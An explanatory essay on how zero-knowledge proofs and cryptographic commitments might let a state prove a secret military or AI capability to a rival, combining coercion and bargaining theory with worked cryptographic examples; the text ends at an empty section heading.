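# Zero-knowledge and cryptographic methods for proving a capability without disclosing it

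## Why a secret capability is hard to use as a threat, and what cryptography offers

A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. According to *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022), for most of the time since, people regarded it as a theoretical construct, too slow for complex uses. That changed when blockchain developers adopted it to keep transactions on public networks private. Researchers have also proposed it for harder cases, such as checking a nuclear warhead without seeing its design. In each case, a prover claims to have something, a verifier doubts the claim, and the prover would lose by showing what it has.

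A state or company with a lead in artificial intelligence may be in the prover's position. The lead gives it leverage over a rival only if the rival believes the lead exists, and the rival could use much of the evidence that would convince it. Cryptography offers a way around this problem, but how much it helps depends on what the rival doubts.

### Coercion works through belief

Coercion means threatening harm to make another party act, which strategists call compellence, or refrain from acting, which they call deterrence. The vocabulary comes largely from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who contrasted coercion with brute force in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. An army that takes a town by force needs to be stronger than the defenders, but it can succeed whatever they believed beforehand. A coercer needs the target to make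 a choice, and the target chooses according to what it expects. The coercer's leverage is therefore future harm that the victim "believes can be withheld or inflicted". The target must also believe that giving way will spare it, or it has no reason to do so.

Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military officers, writes that a threat is credible when its source is known to be both willing and able to do harm. Even credible threats often fail. Biddle cites a review of five empirical studies that put the success rate of compellence at about 35 percent, and she argues that determination, more than raw power, usually decides the outcome. Even a perfect proof of ability would therefore remove only one of several obstacles to a successful threat.

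Ability was the easier part of a nuclear threat to prove. Schelling wrote that everyone took for granted the United States' ability to destroy a large part of Russia. A missile remains dangerous after the enemy learns about it, so its owner loses little by showing it. Montgomery (2019) argues that states have a strong reason to demonstrate their military strength because it is often hard to judge before a war. Demonstrations become a problem when showing a capability would make it useless.

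### The dilemma of the secret capability

Suppose a state has found a secret way into the control systems of a rival's power grid and wants to deter the rival from attacking a neighbour. If it reveals the way in, the rival's engineers will close it and the threat will be gone. If it says nothing, the rival cannot take the danger into account. It could announce that it has a way in without giving details, but a bluffing state would make the same announcement.

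Economists call an unsupported announcement of a secret capability cheap talk. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025) point out in *Undermining Mental Proof* that when speakers have a reason to lie, listeners dismiss the bare assertions of honest speakers along with those of liars. For example, a rival might think there is a 10 percent chance that the speaker has a way into its systems. If speakers who have a way in and speakers who are bluffing are equally likely to announce one, the rival's estimate should still be 10 percent after the announcement.

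*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls a capability clandestine if it may stop working once the adversary knows about it. During the 1960s the United States tracked Soviet ballistic missile submarines very successfully, but kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would build quieter ones. A spy ring then revealed the secret, the Soviets did build quieter submarines, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the capability.

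States have found partial solutions. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released its intercepts of Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow's account was false. Green and Long suggest that the administration could accept the loss of secrecy because the interception method was hardly unique and the Soviet air-defence bureaucracy would be slow to change its procedures. In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, they expect states in general to be more likely to signal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when the adversary's ability to respond is in doubt. By this reasoning, a state is less likely to reveal its way into the power grid if it has only one and a software update would close it.

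Another option is to reveal the effect and hide the mechanism. During the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about how. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. The case is suggestive at best, because the account of the deception relies on the claims of one of its chief architects, and the Soviets might have failed to counter stealth anyway. But the aim was right for anyone who wants to threaten with a secret capability, and a cryptographic proof would pursue it without deception.

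The grid example probably makes the dilemma look sharper than it usually is. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) observes that governments and companies already believe rival hacking teams have serious abilities without knowing the details, because defenders presume that a good enough team can break into any system given time. Reputation therefore makes a threat somewhat credible without disclosure. But it produces only general wariness, and a rival that is already wary has little reason to give up something specific when it hears another threat.

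### Why an AI lead raises the same problem

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the term powerful AI for systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Some writers have claimed that a country holding such systems alone might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way across all levers of power indefinitely. *Demonstrating Restraint* treats the technical possibility of such an advantage as deeply uncertain. The verification problem does not depend on that possibility, since it would also arise with a much smaller lead, such as in finding flaws in other people's software.

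The owner of an AI lead could settle a rival's doubts by sharing the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, but anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Describing the training methods would help the rival build its own model. Showing the results is risky too, because a rival shown a list of software flaws that the model found could repair them. Unlike the owner of the way into the grid, who had only a repair to fear, the owner of an AI lead also has to fear imitation.

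AI capability is also hard to observe from outside. The National Interest's *How AI Will Impact Deterrence* notes that nobody can measure it the way they measure tanks, missiles or submarines. Inspection would itself require an agreement. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* starts from one on which parts of their weights, code, training data and logs nations share, so that none has to hand over everything.

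*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that expert-level AI attack tools could make an adversary's capabilities easier to gauge, because a defender could run the same or similar tools against its own networks and see what gets through. This seems plausible between rivals of roughly equal strength, but it fails where the coercer's claim matters most, when the coercer has tools that the defender lacks.

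A proof convincing enough to deter a rival might also provoke it. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that adversaries who fear a decisive strategic advantage could come to see preventing it as worth the risk of nuclear war.

### Commitments: fixing a secret without showing it

Bamberger and colleagues, writing about law and business, call the choice between disclosing too much and disclosing nothing a verification dilemma. In one of their cases, TargetSmart, a political data firm, gave its source code and client information to an investment firm that wanted to assess it. In a 2018 lawsuit, TargetSmart alleged that the investor had been representing its chief competitor and had leaked the material. TargetSmart could sue under a confidentiality agreement, but hostile states can hardly count on having an agreement they can enforce, which is one reason to look for methods that do not rely on the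 verifier's good behaviour.

The simpler of the two main tools is the commitment, a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it and lets anyone check the secret when the owner discloses it later. Bamberger and colleagues compare it to handing over a locked box now and the key later. In the meantime, nobody can read the paper inside, and the owner cannot replace it.

A common way to build the box is with a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from the fingerprint, or find a second file that matches it. The procedure runs as follows:

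1. The owner writes the secret in a file, adds a long string of random characters, computes the fingerprint of the whole and publishes it.
2. Time passes, and the file stays private.
3. The owner publishes the file, random characters included. Anyone can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the published one.

The random padding protects secrets that are short or easy to guess. Suppose the file held only the name of one of the 5,000 substations in the rival's grid. The rival could fingerprint all 5,000 names almost at once and see which one matched. With 128 random bits also in the file, the rival would have to try each name with each of 2<sup>128</sup> possible strings (about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>), which is more than any computer could try.

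Opening a commitment shows that its owner had this exact file by a certain date. An unopened commitment is no evidence that the file is true or even makes sense, because a bluffer can hash a page of nonsense and get a fingerprint that looks just as valid. The state with a way into the grid therefore can't use a commitment to prove its claim without revealing the secret and losing the threat.

### Zero-knowledge proofs: the two balls

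A zero-knowledge proof aims to convince a verifier that a claim is true without revealing the secret behind it. Maino's University of Bristol lecture notes, *Zero-knowledge Proofs*, introduce the idea with a game. Two balls are identical except that one is red and the other is green. The verifier is red-green colour-blind and doubts that the balls differ. The prover sees the colours and wants to convince him that they do, without telling him which ball is red.

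The verifier shows the prover one of two balls. He then puts both behind his back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows her a ball again. She tells him whether it is the same ball as before. She can always tell if the colours differ, but if they were the same she could only guess, and would be right half the time.

A cheat therefore survives one round with probability 1/2 and *n* rounds with probability (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about one in a million after twenty rounds. The verifier can reduce the remaining doubt as far as he likes by playing more rounds.

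The game has the three properties that cryptographers require of a zero-knowledge proof. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim succeeds, as the prover here does in every round. Soundness means that a false claim is accepted only with a small, stated probability, here (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup>. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim. In the game, the verifier did the swapping himself, so he knew the right answer to each question before he asked it, and at the end he still cannot say which ball is red. He could have written a record of the whole session alone, using a coin to make the random choices, and the formal definitions of zero knowledge build on this observation.

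The proof works only if the prover cannot predict the verifier's coin tosses. Otherwise, she could pass every round with two green balls. The record also would not convince anyone who was not there, because the two players could have staged it. That might suit a coercer who wants to convince only one rival. For other purposes, Bamberger and colleagues describe non-interactive proofs, which are single messages that anyone can check at any time, provided that both sides trust a random value they agreed on beforehand.

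For digital secrets, the statement is the claim that the verifier sees, and the witness is the secret that makes it true. Bamberger and colleagues give a toy example in which the statement is that 77 is the product of two primes, and the witness is the pair 7 and 11. A public program can check the pair by testing that both numbers are prime and multiplying them. Any statement that a program can check in this way can have a zero-knowledge proof. This condition is hard for a coercer to meet, because a program cannot check the claim "We can black out your capital" unless somebody writes a simulation of the grid that the rival accepts as reasonably accurate.

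They also give an example closer to AI. A man claims that he can count the needles on a pine tree at a glance. His friend, a mathematician, pulls off a handful while he isn't looking and asks how many she took. If he subtracts the new count from the old one and gets it right, she has good reason to believe him, and she has learned only a number that she could have counted herself. He has shown that he has an ability, whereas the person with 7 and 11 could show only knowledge of a fact. Much of the value of an AI lead comes from this kind of ability, in this case to solve problems that nobody has posed yet.

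### Four things a target may want to know

A rival could accept a proof as sound and still refuse to give way. It may want to know that the capability exists, that it would work against this target, that it will still work later, and that its owner would use it.

One of the first two can easily be true without the other. An intrusion tool can work perfectly on a test system and fail on the real grid because the operators run a different version of the software or have changed a setting. Evidence about the test system can't show whether the grid differs in these ways.

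A proof shows that a capability exists when the prover makes the proof, but does not show how long it will last. The next routine update may close a way into a rival's grid. The proof may also prompt the rival to close it, because even a perfect zero-knowledge proof reveals that its statement is true, and a rival that learns there is a way into its grid has good reason to look for one. American submarine trackers lost their advantage once the Soviets knew enough to respond. How much a rival must know before it can respond varies from one capability to the next.

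Schelling was mainly concerned with willingness. In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, he wrote that a state needs more than military capability to persuade others that it would fight abroad despite heavy losses and great risk. It must also have the intention to fight, or deliberately acquire it, and communicate it persuasively. A tool for breaking into a grid is a file, so its owner can hash it or run a program on it, but the owner's leaders may not yet have decided whether they would go through with the attack next month.

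## Bargaining models: what a proof would change

A rival that comes to believe in a secret capability may give way, but it may also repair the weakness the capability exploits, copy the method, or attack before the capability grows. Simple bargaining models help work out which response to expect. They treat a dispute as two parties dividing a prize, which they will fight over if they cannot agree.

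### Why states fight when they could settle

War destroys things that both sides value. If two states could foresee how a war would end, they could agree on that outcome in advance and avoid the destruction. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops them. He was not satisfied with the common answer that a state goes to war when it expects to gain more than it loses, because a settlement with the same gains and no fighting would be better still. He concluded that only two explanations really work for leaders who weigh the losses from war and act in their state's interest.

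One is private information. Leaders know things about their own forces and resolve that other governments do not, and they have reasons to misrepresent what they know. A weak state may claim to be strong to get better terms, and a strong one may hide its strength to keep a military advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, many Russians had a very low opinion of the Japanese military. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon quotes, suggested that this may have come from the Japanese army's policy of secrecy.

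The other explanation is the commitment problem. No authority above states enforces their agreements, so a bargain that two states prefer to war can fail because one of them would later have a reason to break it. Fearon also considered prizes that the parties cannot divide, such as a throne, but he found this less convincing because states can usually compensate each other in other ways. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are really commitment problems.

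A proof of capability addresses only part of this. It can show a rival how strong the prover is, but not how determined, and it does not make anyone's promises binding.

### A worked example

Suppose a challenger and a target dispute a prize worth 1. A secret capability gives the challenger a 0.9 probability of winning a war, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. Fighting is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the challenger and 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to the target. Any settlement that gives the challenger between 0.8 and 1.0 leaves neither side worse off than war would. If they settle at the midpoint, the challenger gets 0.9 and the target keeps 0.1, so each is 0.1 better off than if they had fought.

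Now suppose the target doesn't believe the challenger has the capability and thinks the challenger would win only half the time. It expects fighting to be worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so it will concede at most 0.6. The challenger won't accept less than 0.8, so they fight. The war is worth 0.8 to the challenger, as it expected, and nothing to the target, which expected 0.4. If the target had seen a proof and believed it, both would have been better off.

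The target does not need to be certain that the capability is real. If it assigns this probability *q*, it estimates the challenger's chance of winning at 0.5 + 0.4*q* and will concede up to 0.1 more than that. The most it will concede reaches the 0.8 that the challenger requires when *q* is 0.5, so in this example the proof only has to bring the target to even odds. A cryptographic proof that a cheat could pass one time in a million is far stronger than necessary. The target's serious doubts will be about whether the proved statement has much to do with winning the war.

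A proof may also reveal something the target can use to counter the capability. Suppose that after a disclosure the target can cut the challenger's chance of winning by *d*. The range of possible settlements then moves down by *d*, and a settlement at the midpoint gives the challenger 0.9 − *d*. Fighting without disclosing would give it 0.8, so it discloses only if *d* is below 0.1. This threshold is half the total cost of war, because a settlement saves 0.2 and the challenger gets half of the saving.

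If the challenger shows exactly how the capability works, the target may be able to neutralise it completely. The challenger's chance of winning then drops back to 0.5, which makes *d* equal to 0.4 and the settlement worth only 0.5, so the challenger would rather stay silent and fight. If a zero-knowledge proof kept *d* to 0.05, the settlement would be worth 0.85, and the challenger would do better to disclose. In this model, cryptography changes the outcome when it lowers *d* below the threshold.

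The threshold depends on the cost of war and on how the two sides split the saving from avoiding it. The challenger's strength does not affect the threshold, because its chance of winning appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. A challenger that could dictate terms would take the whole saving of 0.2 and could tolerate a *d* of up to 0.2. If war cost each side only 0.02, the threshold under an even split would fall to 0.02. Proofs are therefore most useful when both sides expect war to be very costly. The owner of a large AI lead may expect to win at low cost, in which case it has little reason to disclose anything.

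All these numbers are invented. The model shows that disclosure becomes more attractive as *d* falls and less attractive as the costs of war fall, but it cannot be used to find the value of *d* for a real intrusion tool. The challenger would have to guess that value too, because it depends on what the target's engineers manage to do after the disclosure.

The example also assumes that the target keeps its side of the bargain. A target could agree to terms, use what it learned to close the hole, and then stop complying. This matters less if the target hands over the prize at once, but it matters a great deal for deterrence, where the target's concession is to refrain from attacking, which it can stop doing at any time.

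### When states reveal what they have

Green and Long expect states to signal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when the adversary may struggle to respond. Both conditions keep *d* small. Earlier scholars mostly thought states had few incentives to signal such capabilities, but Green and Long argue that a long peacetime competition changes this.

The political scientist James Holmes explains why in a review of their article (*Article Review 145*, 2020). He writes that earlier work concentrated on crises and wars, when giving up a combat advantage is most dangerous. In peacetime, a display of strength can also win allies and unsettle a rival's partners. The owner may lose just as much military value by revealing a capability, but it gains more than the settlement of a single dispute.

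Green and Long also describe a Cold War case of the opposite choice. According to East German intelligence sources, in the early 1980s the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet command and control, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could apparently have fixed fairly easily the weaknesses it exploited, and Green and Long infer that this is why Washington did not signal it. In the terms of the example, *d* was close to the full value of the programme. But the case rests on alleged intelligence, and a government can have many reasons for saying nothing. Green and Long's main evidence is a long case study of Cold War antisubmarine warfare, which they say confirms their predictions. It makes the mechanism plausible, but one case cannot show how often governments reason this way.

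Holmes thinks that governments can often disclose part of a capability and keep the rest secret. A navy could reveal enough about an anti-ship missile to convince others that the missile can hit ships at a certain distance, without releasing the technical data. Without partial disclosure, observers judge by appearances. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships, with their missiles and antennae in plain view, looked invincible, while American ships, with better technology hidden in their hulls, looked unimpressive.

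The timing of a disclosure can be revealing too. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, uses formal models and historical cases to identify three reasons states may reveal secret capabilities during a crisis: to substitute for direct military action, to reduce the risk in a contest of brinkmanship, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield. Even if a proof is sound, its target might therefore wonder whether the prover is compensating for a weakness.

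So far *d* has covered only the target's defences. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange that followed Green and Long's article, discusses the risk of technological diffusion. A rival that copies a capability can use it in later disputes and perhaps pass it on to other states. The benefit of settling one dispute may not make up for that.

*Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms agreements, argues that when a state uses a technology throughout its military and its civilian economy, demonstrating compliance with an agreement on that technology may expose information about the state's other capabilities. AI seems likely to fit this description, since the same model can write commercial software and search for flaws in a rival's software. An inspector who examined the model for one of these uses could learn about the other.

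### Why silence stays ambiguous

If giving a proof had no drawbacks, a rival could learn a lot from a refusal to give one. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the reasoning in separate 1981 papers, for sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it to buyers. Economists call the result unravelling.

The same reasoning applies to challengers. Suppose they come in five equally common strengths, with chances of winning of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. War costs each side 0.1 as before, so splitting the difference gives a challenger a share equal to the target's estimate of the challenger's chance of winning. If nobody proves anything, the target assumes the average, 0.7, so challengers at 0.9 gain by proving their strength. The average among those who stay silent then drops to 0.65, which gives challengers at 0.8 a reason to prove theirs too. That lowers the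 average to 0.6, and challengers at 0.7 prove their strength, followed by those at 0.6. Only the weakest challengers stay silent, so the target can correctly infer weakness from silence.

The argument fails when some strong challengers can't prove their strength without losing it. Suppose half of the challengers at every strength have a fragile capability that even a careful proof would ruin, while the other half can prove theirs without loss. The fragile half stays silent. In the other half, those at 0.7 and above prove their strength, while those at 0.5 and 0.6 do better by staying silent. The silent group now includes challengers of every strength, with an average of about 0.66. At that estimate, the target will concede at most 0.76. A silent challenger with a true chance of 0.9 still prefers to fight, so the war in the first example still happens.

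Better cryptography would let some of the fragile challengers prove their strength, so silence would become more damaging for the rest. Weak states that now benefit from doubt would benefit less. This effect depends on the rival knowing that a suitable proof was possible, and it is weak where nobody can yet write the claim as a statement that a program can check.

Another way to get the fragile group to disclose is to make disclosure conditional on how the other side will respond. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton study this in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), where the players are computer agents that can make binding commitments that depend on each other's commitments. An agent can promise to reveal its private information only if the other has committed to a suitable response, such as settling on fair terms instead of exploiting what it learns. DiGiovanni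 and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, such agents can avoid the waste that private information would otherwise cause. Governments can't bind themselves in this way, so for states the result is closer to an ideal than a plan. But it shows what the fragile challenger lacks, which is a guarantee about the other side's behaviour that it can check before disclosing.

### What selective proof leaves out

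Inventors have a similar problem, because an investor will not pay for an idea without seeing it and may not need to pay afterward. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game in which the buyer can take for free whatever part of the invention the seller discloses. The seller therefore discloses nothing, and both lose a profitable deal. The paper proposes having AI agents bargain for the two sides inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip, which releases the invention only if the agents agree on a price and otherwise deletes it.

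This would be conditional disclosure enforced by hardware. It fits a sale better than a threat, because a successful sale ends with the buyer holding the secret. A coercer would need a version in which the target's agent reports that it is convinced without ever disclosing the secret.

In an appendix, Stephenson and colleagues consider zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative and raise two objections. The first is adverse selection, which here means that the buyer gets a bad bargain because the seller knew something the buyer did not think to ask about. In their example, a buyer who wants a forklift receives a sound proof that what the seller is offering can lift 10,000 pounds and uses very little petrol, but it turns out to be an elephant. The buyer could have asked whether it needed 40 gallons of water a day, but would have had to think of that question first.

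A target of coercion faces the same difficulty when a valid proof covers only test systems that may differ from the target's own. The target can ask for more proofs, but each one takes computation and discloses a little more about the capability. Stephenson and colleagues doubt that a seller could prove every relevant property of an invention without in effect revealing the invention to the buyer.

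They also point out that a proved property can itself be valuable information. During the Second World War, an announcement that the Manhattan Project had achieved a controlled chain reaction would have helped rival programmes even without technical details, because their scientists would have known that the goal was achievable and could have stopped wasting effort on dead ends. However good the cryptography is, *d* can't fall below the statement's value to the target.

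Reducing one of these problems makes the other worse. "We have a way into some part of your power grid" tells the target's engineers little about where to look, but it could refer to a billing office. "We can open the breakers at your largest substation" would be far more alarming but would also tell them where to look. The prover has to choose a statement somewhere between these, and cryptography can't determine which one. Stephenson and colleagues are arguing for their own mechanism over its competitors, but neither objection depends on that mechanism working well.

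In coercion, a target that is privately convinced of a capability may still do better by pretending to doubt it, since a target that seems hard to persuade may get easier terms. This is less of a problem in a sale, because an investor who likes an invention usually has to admit some interest to get it. A proof that anyone can check makes the target's pretence harder to keep up in front of allies and the public, but it does not force the target to concede anything.

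### When a believed proof leads to war

In the examples so far, the challenger already has the capability. If the challenger is still acquiring it, a proof can have the opposite effect.

Suppose the numbers are the same, except that each side would win a war today with probability 0.5. An even settlement gives the rival 0.5, and fighting now would give it 0.4, so it prefers peace. Once the challenger has the capability, it can reopen the settlement and leave the rival with 0.1. If the rival thinks this will happen with probability *q*, waiting is worth 0.5 − 0.4*q*, which falls below 0.4 when *q* passes 0.25. A rival that puts the probability at 10 percent will wait. If it then receives convincing proof that the capability is coming, it will attack, provided it believes an early war would stop the challenger from getting the capability.

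Both sides would prefer a lasting even split to that war. The challenger would willingly promise one, but the rival knows that the promise will be worthless once the balance of power has changed. Fearon therefore treats preventive war as a commitment problem, which a shift in power alone does not explain. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his argument to the period before one state develops superintelligent AI. It claims that private information and commitment problems both add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war, and that commitment problems matter more. If this is right, better proof of capability would address the less important problem, private information, and could make the commitment problem worse.

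With AI, it is hard to separate an existing capability from a future one. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that a small initial lead might compound into a much larger one, so proof of a modest advantage today could persuade a rival that a decisive advantage will follow. Opinions differ widely on how likely an attack would then be. Of the writers the paper cites, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors rate the probability of preventive conflict high, while Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the research organisation RAND rate it low.

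A state that wanted to prove its lead safely would therefore also have to convince its rival that it would not abuse the lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States might do this and finds two main obstacles, one of which it calls the power-shift problem. A promise holds only if the penalty for breaking it outweighs the gain, and a country with overwhelming power might gain so much that ordinary penalties, such as a damaged reputation, would hardly matter. Spending heavily in advance to show good intentions does not help in the model, because an aggressive state would spend just as much to avoid being attacked before it was ready.

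The other obstacle is the type-shift problem. Even a government that sincerely intends restraint may change its mind, or lose office to people with other plans. *Demonstrating Restraint* gives a condition for this. Let *c* be what a preventive war would cost the rival, *V* what the rival would lose if the stronger state dominated it, and *p* the probability that a restrained state turns aggressive. The rival holds back only if *pV* is no greater than *c*, or equivalently if

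*p* ≤ *c*/*V*.

If domination would be twenty times as bad as a preventive war, the rival will tolerate a risk of at most 5 percent. Under the formula, a rival with more to fear from domination tolerates less risk. Nobody knows the real value of *c* or *V*, so we can't use the formula to tell how close any actual rival is to attacking.

Uncertainty can favour peace here. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that reassurance is much more feasible when a rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other countries' sovereignty. A capability proof aims to remove one of these doubts. Even much weaker signals carry this risk. The paper proposes closer congressional oversight of secret weapons derived from AI, which might reassure rivals but might also alert them that such weapons were coming. It concludes that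 the benefit probably outweighs the danger, because the signal would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage. That defence would not apply to a cryptographic proof, which would be attractive to a coercer because it is strong evidence.

Cryptography might also support the promise of restraint, for example by helping to show that a particular AI system will refuse to help with an attack. But a rival would also need to know that no other powerful system was running in secret, which a proof about one model's weights can't establish. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that checking this could require tracking large amounts of computing hardware across the United States to rule out hidden data centres.

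## Cryptographic theory: what can be proved about knowledge and ability

In the bargaining examples, a proof raised the target's belief that a capability was real and kept *d* small by revealing little that the target could use. Cryptographers define both properties exactly, and their definitions determine which claims the owner of a secret capability can hope to prove.

### What it means to learn nothing

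The colour-blind verifier could have written a record of the ball game by himself, so playing it taught him nothing he could use elsewhere. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) bases its definition of zero-knowledge on this idea. A proof is zero-knowledge if an efficient program, given only the fact that the statement is true, can produce records that nobody can efficiently tell apart from records of real sessions with the prover. This program is now called the simulator. Anything a verifier could work out from a real session, he could also work out from a simulated one, without the prover's help.

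The definition requires a simulator for every efficient verifier, including one who cheats. In the ball game, a cheating verifier could show the prover one of his two balls and then a third ball whose colour he wants to know. Her answer would tell him whether the two match, which he could not have found out alone. One of the examples given by Goldwasser and her co-authors has the same flaw. The prover claims that a number is not a square modulo *x*, and shows it by sorting the verifier's disguised numbers into squares and non-squares. A cheating verifier could slip in 42 and learn whether it is a square modulo *x*, which nobody knows how to compute quickly. In the repaired protocol, the verifier first has to show that he built his questions honestly.

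The verifier may also use anything he already knows, such as records of earlier sessions. Without this provision, Goldwasser and colleagues could not prove that a zero-knowledge protocol stays zero-knowledge when the parties repeat it. The provision also matters for rival states, because a rival with an intelligence service always knows something beforehand.

Most interactive proofs achieve soundness through repetition. The paper's protocol for proving that a number *is* a square at least halves a cheat's chances with each round, as the ball game does. Other protocols catch cheats less often per round, so they need more rounds.

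### Every checkable statement has a proof

The first zero-knowledge proofs dealt with special problems in number theory. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, extended them to every statement whose witness a program can check efficiently. They did it through a colouring puzzle. The prover and verifier both see a network of points joined by lines, and the prover knows how to colour the points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Each round goes as follows:

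1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random (red might become green everywhere), writes each point's colour on a slip of paper and locks each slip in its own box.
2. The verifier picks a line at random.
3. The prover hands over the keys to the two boxes at its ends, and the verifier checks that the colours differ.

If no valid colouring exists, at least one line must fail the check. In a network with 100 lines, a cheating prover therefore passes each round with probability at most 0.99, and after about 1,375 rounds the chance of passing them all is at most one in a million. In each round, the verifier sees only two different colours in a random order. A simulator can produce the same view without a colouring by guessing which line the verifier will pick, putting two different colours in the boxes at its ends, and restarting the round if the guess was wrong.

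On a computer, encryption replaces the boxes. The colouring puzzle is NP-complete, which means that a computer can translate any efficiently checkable statement into a network that has a valid colouring exactly when the statement has a witness. For example, "We hold an input that makes this program crash within a thousand steps" becomes a very large colouring puzzle, and the input becomes its solution. Nobody would prove a software flaw this way in practice, but the result shows that a proof exists.

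The result assumes that secure encryption exists, which it does if there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe there are, but nobody has proved it. In this protocol, only the secrecy of the colouring depends on the assumption. A rival who recorded the session and broke the encryption years later could read the colouring, but even a prover with unlimited computing power could not change a colour after encrypting it.

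### Schnorr's proof of knowledge

For some secrets, there are proofs that take much less computation. The German mathematician Claus Schnorr designed one around 1990 for smart cards. The secret in it is an exponent, and the numbers used in practice are large, but small ones are enough to show how it works.

All multiplication is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 matters. The powers of 2 take eleven different values and then repeat, because 2<sup>11</sup> = 2,048 = 89 × 23 + 1, so exponents matter only modulo 11. The prover's secret is *x* = 7. The public value is *y* = 13, the remainder when 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 is divided by 23. She wants to show that she knows the exponent to which 2 must be raised to give 13.

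1. She picks a random number *r* = 4, keeps it secret, and sends 2<sup>4</sup> = 16.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge *c* = 3.
3. She answers with *s* = *r* + *cx* = 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which leaves 3 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that 2<sup>*s*</sup> equals 16 × *y*<sup>*c*</sup>. The left side is 2<sup>3</sup> = 8. On the right, 13<sup>3</sup> leaves 12, and 16 × 12 = 192 leaves 8.

The check works because 2<sup>*r*+*cx*</sup> is 2<sup>*r*</sup> multiplied by (2<sup>*x*</sup>)<sup>*c*</sup>. The answer by itself does not reveal *x*, because the unknown *r* masks it. Here anyone could find the secret by trying eleven exponents, but real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a feasible way to find it.

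If the prover had to answer a second challenge, *c* = 5, with the same *r*, she would send 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, which is 6 modulo 11. The two answers differ by 3 and the two challenges differ by 2, so anyone with both answers could work out that 2*x* is 3 modulo 11, and therefore that *x* is 7.

This makes the protocol a proof of knowledge. A prover who can answer two different challenges after sending 16 can compute *x*, so in any useful sense she knows it. A bluffer can prepare for at most one challenge, so her chance of success is 1 in 11 here and negligible with large numbers. Cryptographers express this with an extractor, a program that runs the prover, saves her state after the first message, gets an answer to one challenge, then restores the saved state and poses a different challenge. A real verifier cannot rewind the prover, so the secret stays safe as long as she never uses the same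 *r* twice.

A proof that *x* merely exists would be useless, since every number in the cycle is some power of 2. The same is true of existence proofs for many secret capabilities. A rival probably already accepts that its software contains some flaw it hasn't discovered, and wants to know whether this particular adversary has found one.

The record (16, 3, 3) would not convince an outsider, because a forger who doesn't know *x* can pick the challenge 3 and the answer 3 first, then divide 8 by 12 modulo 23 to get the opening message, 16. The live session convinces the verifier only because he saw the 16 before he chose the 3. The forger's method is also the simulator for a verifier who chooses his challenges at random. Protection against a verifier who chooses them strategically takes a little more machinery.

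### From a conversation to a published proof

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir showed how to remove the live verifier. The prover computes the challenge herself by hashing the statement with her first message. Since she cannot predict the hash before choosing that message, she cannot pick the challenge first and work backwards as the forger did. She publishes the first message and the answer, and anyone can recompute the hash and run the check. The usual security argument treats the hash function as returning a truly random value for each new input. No actual function does this, but well-designed ones seem close enough for most protocols.

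Published proofs make bluffing easier in one respect. A bluffer facing a live verifier gets one attempt per session, so a one-in-a-million chance of success is good protection, but a bluffer preparing a published proof can try a million first messages in private and show only the one that worked. Published proofs therefore need far smaller error probabilities. With 2<sup>128</sup> possible challenges, a bluffer who makes 2<sup>80</sup> attempts has only about a 2<sup>−48</sup> chance of success.

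In the first version of their theory, in 1985, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff thought a written proof was much harder to produce than an interactive one because its author "has to answer in advance all possible questions" (quoted by Wojtowicz and DeDeo). Hashing avoids this difficulty by making the question unpredictable, so the author doesn't have to answer every possible one.

An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who chose the challenges, while a published one convinces everybody who trusts the hash function. A coercer who uses a private session lets the target give way without its public learning why, but the target cannot pass the evidence to an ally who was not there. A published proof reaches allies, but it also reaches every other state that might want to look for the same weakness, and nobody can withdraw it. Answering a fresh challenge shows that the prover has the secret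 now, whereas a published proof could be years old unless the prover included something recent and unpredictable in the hash, such as that morning's stock prices.

### Proofs about long computations

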